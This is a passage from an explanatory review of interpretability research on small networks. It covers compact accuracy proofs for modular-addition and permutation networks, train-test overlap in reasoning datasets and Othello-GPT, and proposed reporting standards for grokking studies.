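Wu and colleagues also found that each neuron's weights came from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and were constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. Neither earlier account had fully explained how the neurons work together. According to Wu and colleagues, the network learns a small set of vectors, and each of the representation's matrices only reorders that set. For the main representation of S₅, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25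 ordered pairs of vectors.

This account explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The less common one needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the competing accounts with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method uses an explanation to prove a lower bound, or guaranteed minimum, on the network's accuracy. The proof consists of a program that calculates the bound from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

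A brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the network's exact accuracy, but it is very long and uses no explanation of the algorithm. A program that always returns 0% as a lower bound on accuracy is short and valid but useless. A good explanation should allow a program to skip most of the brute-force computation and still guarantee a high accuracy.

Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. They gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied the number that received the most.

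One of the shorter proofs uses the structure of the attention layer to show that the program only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 5, 20, 9, 12, it checks sequences made from 20, 12 and 5, and sequences made from 20, 12 and 9. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. Even shorter proofs rely on the description of how attention grows with the size of a number, and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

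| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Best of the still shorter proofs | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among some proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, which suggests that the method measures how good an explanation is. But the last two rows use essentially the same explanation, and one bound is twice as high as the other only because of the mathematical technique. A low bound may therefore mean that the proof is crude, not that the explanation is wrong. Worst-case errors can also compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices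 separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination was large enough to make the bound useless.

### Proofs for the permutation networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Brute force gave an average accuracy bound of 100%, while a proof based on the coset account gave 0% for every network. A proof based on their own account took about a third as long as brute force and gave an average bound of 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest.

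The coset account's 0% doesn't refute it, because the account doesn't specify how strongly a neuron responds when its inputs fail to cancel, and the proof therefore had to use the worst case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. The matrix account left open how the hidden layer multiplies, and Wu and colleagues obtained no useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

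Many of the networks with a bound of 0% differed from the paper's own explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking neurons for some of the vector pairs. Those networks were still highly accurate, so testing them on every input would not have revealed that the explanation didn't fit.

### How the pizza network doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had shown that the pizza network's hidden layer doubles angles, mainly by examining its output on all inputs. To find out how the layer does this, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 fixed-attention transformers from different random seeds in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). They again trained on 80% of the pairs modulo 59, long enough to reach 100% accuracy on all pairs.

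They concluded that the layer performs numerical integration, which means estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. The exact area is given by

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side has its peak at the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. Its phase φ sets the rectangle's position, and its weights set the width. The height is the neuron's response to the input, the first factor in the formula, multiplied by its effect on candidate c, the second factor. For this to work, the phase of a neuron's output wave must be twice that of its input wave. In the main network, this held almost exactly.

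Running the layer on every input showed that the rectangles missed the true area by only 3% to 5% of its average size. A proof that didn't go through every input could only bound the error at 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The explanation is therefore accurate but incomplete, since it doesn't account for how well the errors of neighboring rectangles cancel.

The explanation also fitted some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Of these 100, 78 also closely followed the phase doubling at all their main frequencies.

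Yip and colleagues then found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in their main network's scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The clock formula fits better because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which raises the right answer's score for pairs on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza formula is weak.

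In the earlier example with p = 5, the pizza scores the right answer at 1, 0.81 and 0.31 for the inputs (3, 3), (0, 1) and (2, 4). If the extra term has 0.4 times the weight of the main one, the scores become 0.60, 0.69 and 0.63, which are almost equal, as they would be for a clock. A researcher who recorded every score on every input could therefore mistake such a network for a clock, although its hidden layer mainly carries out the pizza. Zhong and colleagues trained with much stronger weight decay, which may have left less of this correction in their networks.

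### What exhaustive checks can establish

Researchers often explain a network by building a simplified version and checking that it gives the same outputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simplified version can match the original on inputs like the training data but diverge from it on others. The study trained transformers on balanced brackets and code completion, then simplified their internal representations by clustering them or reducing their dimensions. The simplified versions tended to match the originals less well on new kinds of input, such as more deeply nested brackets. They sometimes failed to generalize where the original did, and sometimes generalized better than the original.

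In modular addition, a researcher can compare the network's answers with the explanation's predictions on every input and find any disagreement. But this is a weak test of an explanation. The instruction "add a and b and keep the remainder" gives the same answers as every perfectly accurate network, whether the network uses the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or a lookup table. Checking all the outputs establishes the network's accuracy in the format tested and rules out any explanation that predicts a wrong answer.

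Running an altered network on every input shows exactly which answers depend on the altered part. Keeping only one circle was a good way to distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because the two would produce different patterns of errors. Reversing signs could not rule out a lookup table, which would respond in the same way. No finite set of interventions can rule out every alternative, so the conclusion depends on which rival explanations the researchers tested.

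An explanation that predicts internal values can also be checked on every input, as Yip and colleagues did for the hidden layer. Close agreement shows that the description is accurate across the input space, but not why. A compact proof with a high bound goes further by showing that the structure in the explanation is enough to guarantee most of the right answers. Wu and colleagues reached a bound of at least 95% for 45 of their 100 networks. Each bound applies only to the network whose weights were used in the proof, so a network trained from another seed needs its own bound.

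## Does overlap also arise in tasks with longer inputs?

Training and test data can also overlap in tasks with longer inputs, such as strings, stories, game records and short programs, because most datasets mix long inputs with short ones and there are few different short inputs. This can happen even when a task has far more possible inputs than any training set could hold, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length.

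Suppose a program draws 10,000 strings of zeros and ones for training. For each string it picks a length from 1 to 10 with equal probability, then picks the digits at random. Each length gets about 1,000 strings, so the earlier coverage formula applies to each length separately. The last column gives the memorizer's score on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the string has an even number of ones.

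| Length | Possible strings | Share seen in training | Memorizer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 126 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 128 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 99% |
| 9 | 512 | 86% | 93% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 81% |

The training set contains about 77% of all 2,046 strings, but about 95% of the examples in a test set drawn the same way also appear in training, because the program picks each short string much more often than each long one. The memorizer scores 97% on that test set, and its score falls as the strings get longer. A researcher could mistake this decline for the behavior of a network that has learned the rule but makes more errors on harder inputs.

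Allowing longer strings reduces overlap less than one might expect. With lengths from 1 to 20, there are over two million possible strings, and 10,000 examples cover only 0.3% of them, but about 46% of the test set still repeats training strings. If the program picked from all the strings with equal probability, only about 0.5% of the test set would.

Sampling without repetition avoids overlap. *Sequence Length is a Domain* (2021) drew 30,000 different binary strings of 11 to 15 digits and used 28,000 of them to train networks on simple editing tasks. There are 63,488 binary strings of these lengths, so training covered 44% of them, similar to the share in many modular addition experiments. The networks handled every unseen string in this length range correctly on all tasks except reversal. There may be too few very short strings to fill a test set, so *Learning Transductions and Alignments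 with RNN Seq2seq Models* (2023) allowed duplicates at lengths 1 and 2 only.

Researchers can also test only on inputs longer than any in training, which can't be exact repeats. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) trained models to find the most frequent symbol in a string drawn from a 52-symbol alphabet. Models trained on strings of up to 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60, where guessing among the symbols would give about 2%. But a low score on such a test doesn't show that a model memorized its examples, because it may have learned a rule that works only up to the training length.

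### Measured overlap in reasoning datasets

*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) measured train-test overlap in bAbI, a collection of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks. In task 17, which asks about the relative positions of objects, 23.2% of the test samples also appeared in training. For task 19, which asks for a path between two places, the comparison included only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and 80.2% of these combinations in the test set also appeared in training. Both tasks had 10,000 training and 1,000 test samples.

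Repeats alone can't explain the best scores on these tasks. An earlier model, STM, scored 99.98% on task 19. Even if it got every repeated item right, it must also have got about 99.9% of the rest right. The overlap matters more for middling scores. The Universal Transformer scored 93.9% on the same task, but it could have got only 69% of the new combinations right.

Shi and colleagues also fault the stories for always using the same four names and four relations, and for letting a model answer from only one or two sentences. A new test item can therefore closely resemble many training items without repeating any of them.

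Each sample in StepGame, Shi and colleagues' own dataset, describes between one and ten spatial relations among entities named by 26 letters. There are 10,400 possible samples with one relation and over 23 million with two. The training set has 10,000 samples for each number of relations from one to five. They found that 1.09% of test samples repeated training samples, and all of these had one relation.

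If the samples had been drawn uniformly and independently, about 62% of the one-relation test samples, or at least 6% of the whole test set, would have been repeats. The actual sampling or the counting method must therefore have been different.

The count also leaves out equivalent samples. "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" describe the same arrangement, and the question can ask about either entity first. The 10,400 one-relation samples therefore describe only 2,600 different arrangements, and 10,000 uniform draws would cover about 98% of them.

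STM scored only 53% on StepGame samples with one relation and 15% on those with five, where guessing among the nine answers would give 11%. The drop from its bAbI score doesn't show how much overlap had helped on bAbI, because StepGame also uses more varied wording and adds distracting sentences to the test stories but not the training stories.

### New problems made of familiar parts

An input can be new as a whole even though every step needed to solve it appeared in training. To multiply 7 by 49 by hand, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then calculates 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. The problem 7 × 349 starts with the same steps. There are only 100 pairs of digits to multiply, so even a modest training set covers all of them many times.

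*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to measure this kind of overlap. It represents a solution as a computation graph, where each node is an intermediate value with arrows from the values used to calculate it. A node's "full computation" is the node and everything that leads to it. That computation counts as seen if the same subgraph occurs anywhere in the training solutions. In the example, the full computation of 34 includes both digit products and the carry.

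Dziri and colleagues compared the subgraphs in right and wrong answers to multiplication problems and a dynamic programming task (choosing numbers from a list for the largest sum, without choosing two adjacent numbers). Subgraphs from right answers appeared in training significantly more often. They conclude that the models largely match patterns instead of applying a general procedure.

This result partly follows from how the comparison was made, because the subgraphs come from the steps the model wrote. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 61, no correct training solution contains that step, so wrong answers will tend to have rarer subgraphs whatever caused the error. Another finding is harder to explain this way. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written steps with at least one mistake, so the models can't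 have obtained those answers just by following the steps.

Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. They listed every question up to a certain size and held out 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model was nearly perfect on held-out questions of familiar sizes but failed on larger ones, even after 420,000 steps. If the list included both orders of each product, about 80% of the held-out questions also appeared in training with the factors swapped. The lack of late improvement on larger questions doesn't conflict with grokking on modular tables, because grokking there means success on held-out cells of the same table, not on larger numbers.

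Later work suggests that the failure on multiplication comes more from the training method than from the transformer. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that standard training fails, but that a model learns to combine distant digits correctly when trained with implicit chain-of-thought, which gradually removes the written steps during training. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) goes further and argues that the distance between digits comes from how the calculation is laid out, since each step of long multiplication uses only two digits and a carry.

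### Parts that behave alike

A learner can also handle new inputs by detecting that two fragments are interchangeable. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they appear in at least k identical contexts in the training data and give the same result every time.

Suppose a learner is trained to add three numbers modulo 5, and its training set contains 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 and 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. The fragments "1 + 3" and "2 + 2" give the same answer when followed by "+ 0". If the training set also contains 1 + 3 + 4 = 3, the learner can swap the fragments and conclude that 2 + 2 + 4 = 3 without knowing how to add.

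The k-coverage of a training set consists of every input that such swaps can reach from a training input. Coverage as used so far counts only the inputs that appeared in training. A small training set can have a very large k-coverage.

Chang and colleagues tested this on a two-step task with 50 symbols. One random table combines the first two symbols into an intermediate symbol, and a second random table combines that with the third symbol. Because the tables are random, a model can't use properties such as commutativity. They trained on 70% of the cells in each table, which allows about 61,000 different inputs.

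With 5,000 training examples, the k-coverage for k = 1 already included every held-out combination of familiar cells, so a single shared context was enough evidence in principle. In practice, the networks needed about 20,000 examples to get all of these combinations right. In a network trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose faster on inputs supported by more shared contexts and stayed at chance on inputs outside the k-coverage.

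The amount of data needed grew roughly as the number of symbols to the power 2.26, and this exponent barely changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The number of possible inputs grows as the cube of the number of symbols, so the share of inputs needed shrinks as symbols are added, as in the theory for modular addition.

Swapping works badly when one symbol affects the answer by two routes. In a variant where the second symbol also enters the second step directly, two fragments with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if their second symbols match. A network trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 inputs reached 96% accuracy on held-out inputs after 36,000 epochs. But it represented the same intermediate result differently depending on the second symbol, so it did not compute the intended intermediate step despite its high accuracy.

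Work on combining stored facts raises a similar doubt. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that transformers could learn to chain facts through grokking, but did not do so systematically outside the training distribution. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a grokked model does not necessarily use the circuit thought to produce generalization, and that a model can acquire that circuit without grokking.

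### Different steps, same function

A new sequence of steps may compute a function that the network has already seen in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026), networks apply chains of simple functions to six-letter strings. For example, one chain keeps the vowels, takes the most frequent letter and sorts the result. Another takes the most frequent letter, sorts and then keeps the vowels. Both turn "banana" into "a", and they agree on every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel. If one chain is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the network can succeed on those strings by treating the test chain as if it were the training chain.

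Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test chains that had such an equivalent in training. For networks trained only on final answers, accuracy on unseen chains rose from near zero when no test chain had an equivalent to roughly 80% when all of them did. In a separate dataset built from random letter substitutions, where no two chains were equivalent, these networks scored 0%. Networks trained on both intermediate results and final answers were nearly perfect on new chains of the same length.

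Accuracy depends heavily on how strictly "equivalent" is defined. Pruthi and colleagues linked two chains if they agreed on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs. When they instead required 95% agreement, accuracy was 84%, although the training and test sets supposedly shared no equivalents. This was because many partly equivalent chains remained in both sets. By contrast, the 1% rule puts two chains in the same set even if they rarely agree, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from a test set that is further from the training data in other ways.

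Accuracy also fell when functions appeared in different positions in training and testing, a gap in coverage similar to a missing row in a modular table. In a larger test, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs. Accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that compute the same functions, and only slightly otherwise. The researchers don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, since real programs differ in many ways that they couldn't control.

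A test can be easier than it looks even if it repeats no training items. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) trained models to find moves that turn one 6 × 6 grid of digits into another. There are about 10⁵³ combinations of a starting grid and up to nine moves, and none of the test items appeared among the 30 million training items. The largest model solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test and 55.3% of a test built from moves whose effects partly cancel or hide each other. On the hardest third of the second test, with 9 to 12 moves, it solved 15.8%.

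The gap between the two tests remained at solution lengths the model had trained on, so length doesn't fully explain it. The lower scores on harder puzzles show that a random held-out test mostly contains typical cases and can miss unusual ones, but they don't show that the model had memorized anything.

### Removing a branch of Othello

Game records are long inputs, but their opening moves come from a small set. Othello has only 8,200 possible sequences for the first six moves, so each appears about 2,400 times on average in 20 million random games, even though whole games almost never repeat.

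Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. At each point in a held-out game, they checked whether the move it ranked highest was legal. To test whether the network had memorized sequences, they also trained it on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree.

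| Training data | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 93.29% |
| Championship games | 5.17% |
| 20 million random games | 0.01% |
| 20 million random games, none opening with C5 | 0.02% |

If the last figure is an average over games with all four openings, the error rate on C5 games alone could be at most about 0.08%. Memorized sequences can't explain an error rate this low, because every C5 sequence was new from its first move.

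The training data still included games closely related to the removed C5 games. Li and colleagues note that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some test positions may have occurred in training games. The four openings are also equivalent by symmetry, so rotating or reflecting the board can turn any C5 game into a legal game with one of the other three openings. These symmetric games are the counterpart of mirror pairs, but they probably helped the network little. The input labels the squares with unrelated symbols, so the network would have to learn the symmetry, and 20 million games would rarely include the reflected version of a particular long game.

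*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) cites the experiment as ruling out recall of previously seen continuations, which is a fair reading. The experiment can't show that the network tracks the board, because local rules about nearby squares might also predict legal moves. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the board from the network's activations. It misclassified 1.7% of the squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% when it used an untrained network's activations. Changing the activations to represent a different board also changed the predicted moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies found that the network represents the board in a simpler, linear form.

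### Scoring each kind of novelty separately

In the variable-assignment task of Exoo and colleagues, inputs such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19" rarely repeat exactly because they have room for several assignments and random padding. But every input ends in one of 3,481 sums modulo 59, so holding out random inputs would have tested almost no new sums.

Exoo and colleagues instead withheld about 30% of the sums in every form. They also barred some letters from one side of the addition, so that training might include "14 + b" but never "b + 14". The network scored 99.4% on withheld sums and 99.6% on letters in unfamiliar positions.

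The separate scores were useful because the two abilities appeared at different times, which an average over all test inputs could have hidden. Between about steps 5,000 and 14,500, the network handled most inputs well but still did worse on letters in unfamiliar positions, mainly because it mishandled the letter b.

The description of the split doesn't mention removing 3 + 1 from the training set when 1 + 3 is withheld. The network's final layers receive something very close to the sum of the two numbers' representations, so they can hardly distinguish the two orders. A network that only memorized the training sums and ignored order would get about 70% of the withheld sums right. To score 99.4%, the network must have got at least 98% of the remaining withheld sums right, so the overlap doesn't invalidate the result.

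### What carries over from modular tables

The memorizer is still a useful baseline for longer inputs if researchers calculate its score separately for each length or part. Equivalent inputs are also still a problem, but they are harder to find. Researchers can list all the mirror pairs in modular addition, but for chains of functions, Pruthi and colleagues had to estimate equivalence from samples, and their results depended on the cutoff.

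Tasks with longer inputs have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. If a model makes no errors on a random sample of 1,000 long inputs, its error rate could still be up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and the errors could all fall on rare kinds of input.

In one respect, a table with two inputs is a stricter test than a longer task. Adding different numbers to the same number always gives different answers, so no two symbols in the table are interchangeable in Chang and colleagues' sense, and a network can't fill any blank cell by swapping fragments. If it fills the cells correctly, it must be using something else, such as addition itself or commutativity, which Chang and colleagues classify as a separate route to generalization. With three numbers to add, swapping becomes possible, so the same held-out accuracy is weaker evidence that the network has learned addition.

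With large language models, researchers often can't check the training data. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, worked around this by asking models to continue patterns made of randomly chosen tokens, which are very unlikely to have occurred in training. The models could do this, so they weren't just recalling text, but they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, which shouldn't affect a general copying procedure. Even when an input as a whole is new, a model's success can depend on how often its tokens appeared in training.

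## What should a study report for its claims to be trusted?

A reader who knows which pairs the network trained on can check a modular addition study for every kind of overlap described so far, because all 9,409 pairs modulo 97 can be listed. Papers differ widely in how much they report about the training pairs. Several groups have proposed reporting rules for interpretability or for machine learning in general.

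### Existing proposals

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, start from the two conflicting explanations of the permutation networks, both of which had passed peer review. They propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, from which the field could develop shared guidelines. In their draft guidelines, they ask researchers to document the data source, random seeds and training procedure, and to publish checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). They also ask for negative controls, in which an explanation fails if it still seems to fit after the labels or weights are randomized.

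A result can be reproducible without supporting the claim built on it. Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary medical study that claims to have found the parts of a model that flag possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce its main plots, but the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors measure the lead of "urgent" over the alternative, several of the parts have almost no effect, and the central claim fails.

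Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on causal claims, such as the claim that a particular circuit produces a behavior. They borrow a norm from econometrics, where researchers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. They call these identification assumptions and distinguish them from validation, which only shows that an explanation fits. For example, if deleting five frequencies ruins an addition network's accuracy, this validates the claim that the network needs them. To conclude that the network uses the clock algorithm, researchers would also have to assume that no other algorithm would depend on the same frequencies, but the pizza algorithm could depend on them too.

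Lin and Liu audited ten papers, mostly on language models, along four dimensions.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | None did both; two made an explicit claim without a basis, and eight only implied one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a section for them; six discussed them partly |
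| Does the paper test whether its assumptions might be false? | None did; three included a partial sensitivity analysis |
| Does a validation measure take the place of identification? | Fully in five, partly in three |

The two papers that kept validation and identification apart were both critiques of existing methods. In a follow-up with 30 papers, two coders found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. This evidence is limited because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text wouldn't appear. They also agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how fully each disclosed its assumptions. The ten-paper audit searched the main texts, but it used a single coder and a hand-picked sample. It shows that prominent papers leave out their assumptions, but not how common this is, as Lin and Liu acknowledge.

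One proposal is that a paper should state in its abstract whether its claim is causal, and name the strategy that supports the claim. It should then list its assumptions, test each one or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behavior the explanation covers, whether findings are stable across seeds and settings, whether the identified parts cause the behavior, and whether people can use the explanation. Their causal measures include

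necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts) / (performance of the whole network)

sufficiency = (performance with only the parts) / (performance of the whole network).

A study should report both sufficiency and necessity, because sufficiency alone can fail to distinguish a network that memorizes addition from one that computes it by adding angles. Suppose a network has memorized the whole addition table modulo 113, and a researcher tests whether five frequencies explain its answers. Keeping only those frequencies leaves accuracy at 100%, so sufficiency is 1, as it would be for the network that adds angles. Removing them also leaves accuracy at 100%, so necessity is 0, whereas it would be about 0.99 for the network that adds angles.

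The best-known work on contaminated tests outside interpretability is Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports that they had found 294 affected papers in 17 fields by 2023, and 648 in 30 fields by mid-2024. Their taxonomy of leakage includes having no separate test set, duplicates across the training and test sets, and test examples that depend on training examples. In modular addition, these correspond to full coverage, exact repeats and mirror pairs. Kapoor, Narayanan and others later published REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientific research that uses machine learning. Researchers who use it report how they kept training and test data separate and how they dealt with duplicates and dependencies.

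Roth measured how different kinds of leakage affect AUC on 2,047 ordinary datasets. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Rescaling the data with the test set included, which textbooks warn against, changed AUC by no more than 0.005. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045 on average. Copying test rows into the training data had the most consistent effect on models that can store individual examples, such as decision trees. These effect sizes may not carry over to modular arithmetic, but the networks used there can also store individual examples, often the whole table.

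None of the three interpretability proposals covers how many inputs a task has or how many of them the network trained on. Lan and colleagues ask for leakage checks and recommend a stricter held-out set when leakage is plausible, but no such set exists once training has covered every input. Barez and colleagues come close to discussing mirror pairs when they ask whether an explanation holds across paraphrases of the same input. But they use equivalent inputs to test stability and don't address the risk that one of them reveals the answer to another.

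### A standard for small input spaces

The table below draws together the failures described in the earlier sections. It is not a published standard.

| What to report | Failure it catches | Extra training? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the input space | Readers can't work out coverage or a baseline | No |
| Sampling scheme: listed and split, or drawn at random | Exact repeats between training and test data | No |
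| Coverage at the end of training | A "test" score on inputs the network has trained on | No |
| Exact and symmetry-equivalent overlap, with a separate score for held-out inputs that have no equivalent in training | Copied answers that look like generalization | No |
| Memorizer's score, with and without the task's simple symmetries | A plateau of memorized answers mistaken for chance or for partial learning | No |
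| Split rule and random seed | An unshuffled list, or a split that shares a symmetry with the task | No |
| Results over several splits as well as several training seeds | A result that depends on one choice of pairs | Yes |
| Number of discarded runs and the rule for discarding them | Success rates inflated by selection | No |
| A structured split, such as a held-out block | Success limited to blanks scattered among familiar combinations | Yes |
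| Random-label control on the same split, with one label for both orders of a pair | Leaks, and internal measures that find structure where there is no rule | Yes |
| Inputs used to test the explanation, and the rival explanations considered | An explanation that fits only some inputs, or that fits every accurate network | Usually not |

To measure how much results depend on the train-test split, a study needs several splits, not just several training seeds. In the extreme case where networks always generalize on half of all possible splits and never on the other half, a study that trains 16 networks on one split would report a success rate of either 0% or 100%, although the true rate is 50%. Training four networks on each of four splits would take about as much compute and would probably show that success depends on the split.

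A structured split needs more interpretation than the other items. A network may fail because training gave it no information about a number, as with a missing row. The researcher should therefore say in advance what success and failure would mean.

For an ordinary study, much of this fits in a short note. Here is an example with invented results:

> We trained networks on addition modulo 97. We listed all 9,409 ordered pairs, shuffled them with seeds 0 to 3, and split each shuffled list in half. No pair appears in both halves, but about 2,330 of the 4,705 held-out pairs have their mirror pair, (b, a) for (a, b), in training. A model that only memorized the training pairs would get 1% of the held-out pairs right, or 50% if it ignored order. We trained four networks per split and discarded none. Held-out accuracy was 99.9% for pairs with a mirror pair in training and 99.7% for pairs without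 one. We tested our explanation on all 9,409 pairs.

### How published set-ups compare

In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe their split in unusual detail. They trained a 48-layer transformer on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97. Their appendix gives the number of valid pairs for each operation, the number on each side of the random 50% split, the split seed (0), the five training seeds and the number of training steps (100,000 unless stated otherwise). A reader can calculate coverage and the memorizer's score from the paper alone.

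The study also included a random-label control. Its main claim is that a network's weights become simpler when it generalizes, so the control tested whether this also happens in a network with no rule to learn. The control network's weights did not become simpler, which makes it less likely that long training alone simplifies them. The main omission is a second train-test split. The protocol also lists only overall accuracy, although in addition and multiplication about half of the held-out pairs (a, b) have their mirror pair (b, a) in the training set.

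Opus and Lu decided in advance to compare networks before and after generalization only at training fractions where at least 12 of the 16 networks reached both stages. Of the networks trained on 30% of the table, 11 did, so they left that group out and did not extend the five unfinished runs. They also listed seven departures from their registered plan, including controls they had not run.

In Opus and Lu's experiments, the number of networks that generalized rose from none of 16 with 25% of the table to 11 with 30% and all 16 with 40%. But they used only one split per fraction, and the smaller training sets were not subsets of the larger ones, so, as they point out, the effect of the fraction can't be separated from the effect of the particular pairs. More data probably helped, since Nanda and colleagues found the same trend, but these counts don't measure how much. Opus and Lu recommend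 using several splits per fraction, preferably with nested training sets.

The memorizer baseline also helps interpret Opus and Lu's results. With 25% of pairs used for training, the median test accuracy was 0.87%, about what guessing would give. A memorizer that ignored order would have scored about 25%, so most of these networks had not learned to reuse an answer when the inputs were swapped. Two networks reached 4.6% and 5.8%, which Opus and Lu rightly decline to call partial generalization. A separate score for test pairs whose mirror pair was in training could show whether copied answers explain those accuracies. With 40% used for training, every network got all 7,661 held-out pairs right, so mirror pairs are not a concern there.

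Truong used separate runs to design the study and to test its main claim. Truong asked whether two networks that look alike during training also respond alike to a temporary increase in weight decay. Truong developed the procedure on five pairs of runs, then applied it unchanged to ten newly trained pairs. In the new runs, the response of a given checkpoint was highly reproducible.

Truong then asked whether 15 measurements of a network's internals could identify checkpoints that would respond alike. The measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1% over simpler measures such as loss. But in a placebo test that shuffled the extra information between runs, 30% of the trials did at least as well. Without that test, the improvement would have looked like good evidence that the measurements help. All the runs used one fixed split, so their test losses are comparable, but another split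 might give different results.

*Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic via Position Curriculum* uses more than one split. Each of its three seeds determines both the shuffling of the pairs and the randomness in training, so the study's averages don't depend on a single choice of pairs. If the three runs differed, though, a reader couldn't tell whether the split or the training caused the difference. Mirror pairs alone can't explain the average score of 96.8% in the fixed format. Even if the networks correctly answered every held-out pair whose mirror pair was in training, they must have averaged about 94% on the rest.

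Researchers often describe a split by citing an earlier paper. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) trains on a random 50% of the addition table modulo 97 and cites Power and colleagues for the set-up. Power and colleagues' best-known curve also used a 50% split, but for division, where swapping the inputs usually changes the answer. A model that memorized the training answers and ignored input order would score about 1% on held-out division problems and 50% on held-out sums, so a split copied from one operation to another may no longer test the same thing. The 2026 paper also includes a table modulo 10 with every cell marked as training or validation. A table like this makes an unshuffled or symmetric split easy to see.

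Such a picture would help with *The Local Interaction Basis* by Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024). They trained transformers on "the first 30%" of the pairs modulo 113, using five seeds, and reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets. In describing the split, they don't say whether they shuffled the pairs first. Programs often shuffle a list and take the first part, which gives an ordinary random split.

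If the pairs were still in order, from (0, 0) and (0, 1) onward, the first 3,830 would cover the rows for 0 to 32 and most of the row for 33. No training pair would start with a number above 33, yet both numbers would be above 33 in 6,241 of the 8,939 held-out pairs. Perfect accuracy would then be much more impressive. The pairs were more likely shuffled, because a network that treats the two positions differently would otherwise have had no practice with most numbers in the first position. Readers could check the public code, but the paper could have stated whether the pairs were shuffled.

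The memorizer would score about 30% in both cases, so its score doesn't distinguish them. The table compares the set-ups for which the number of training seeds is known.

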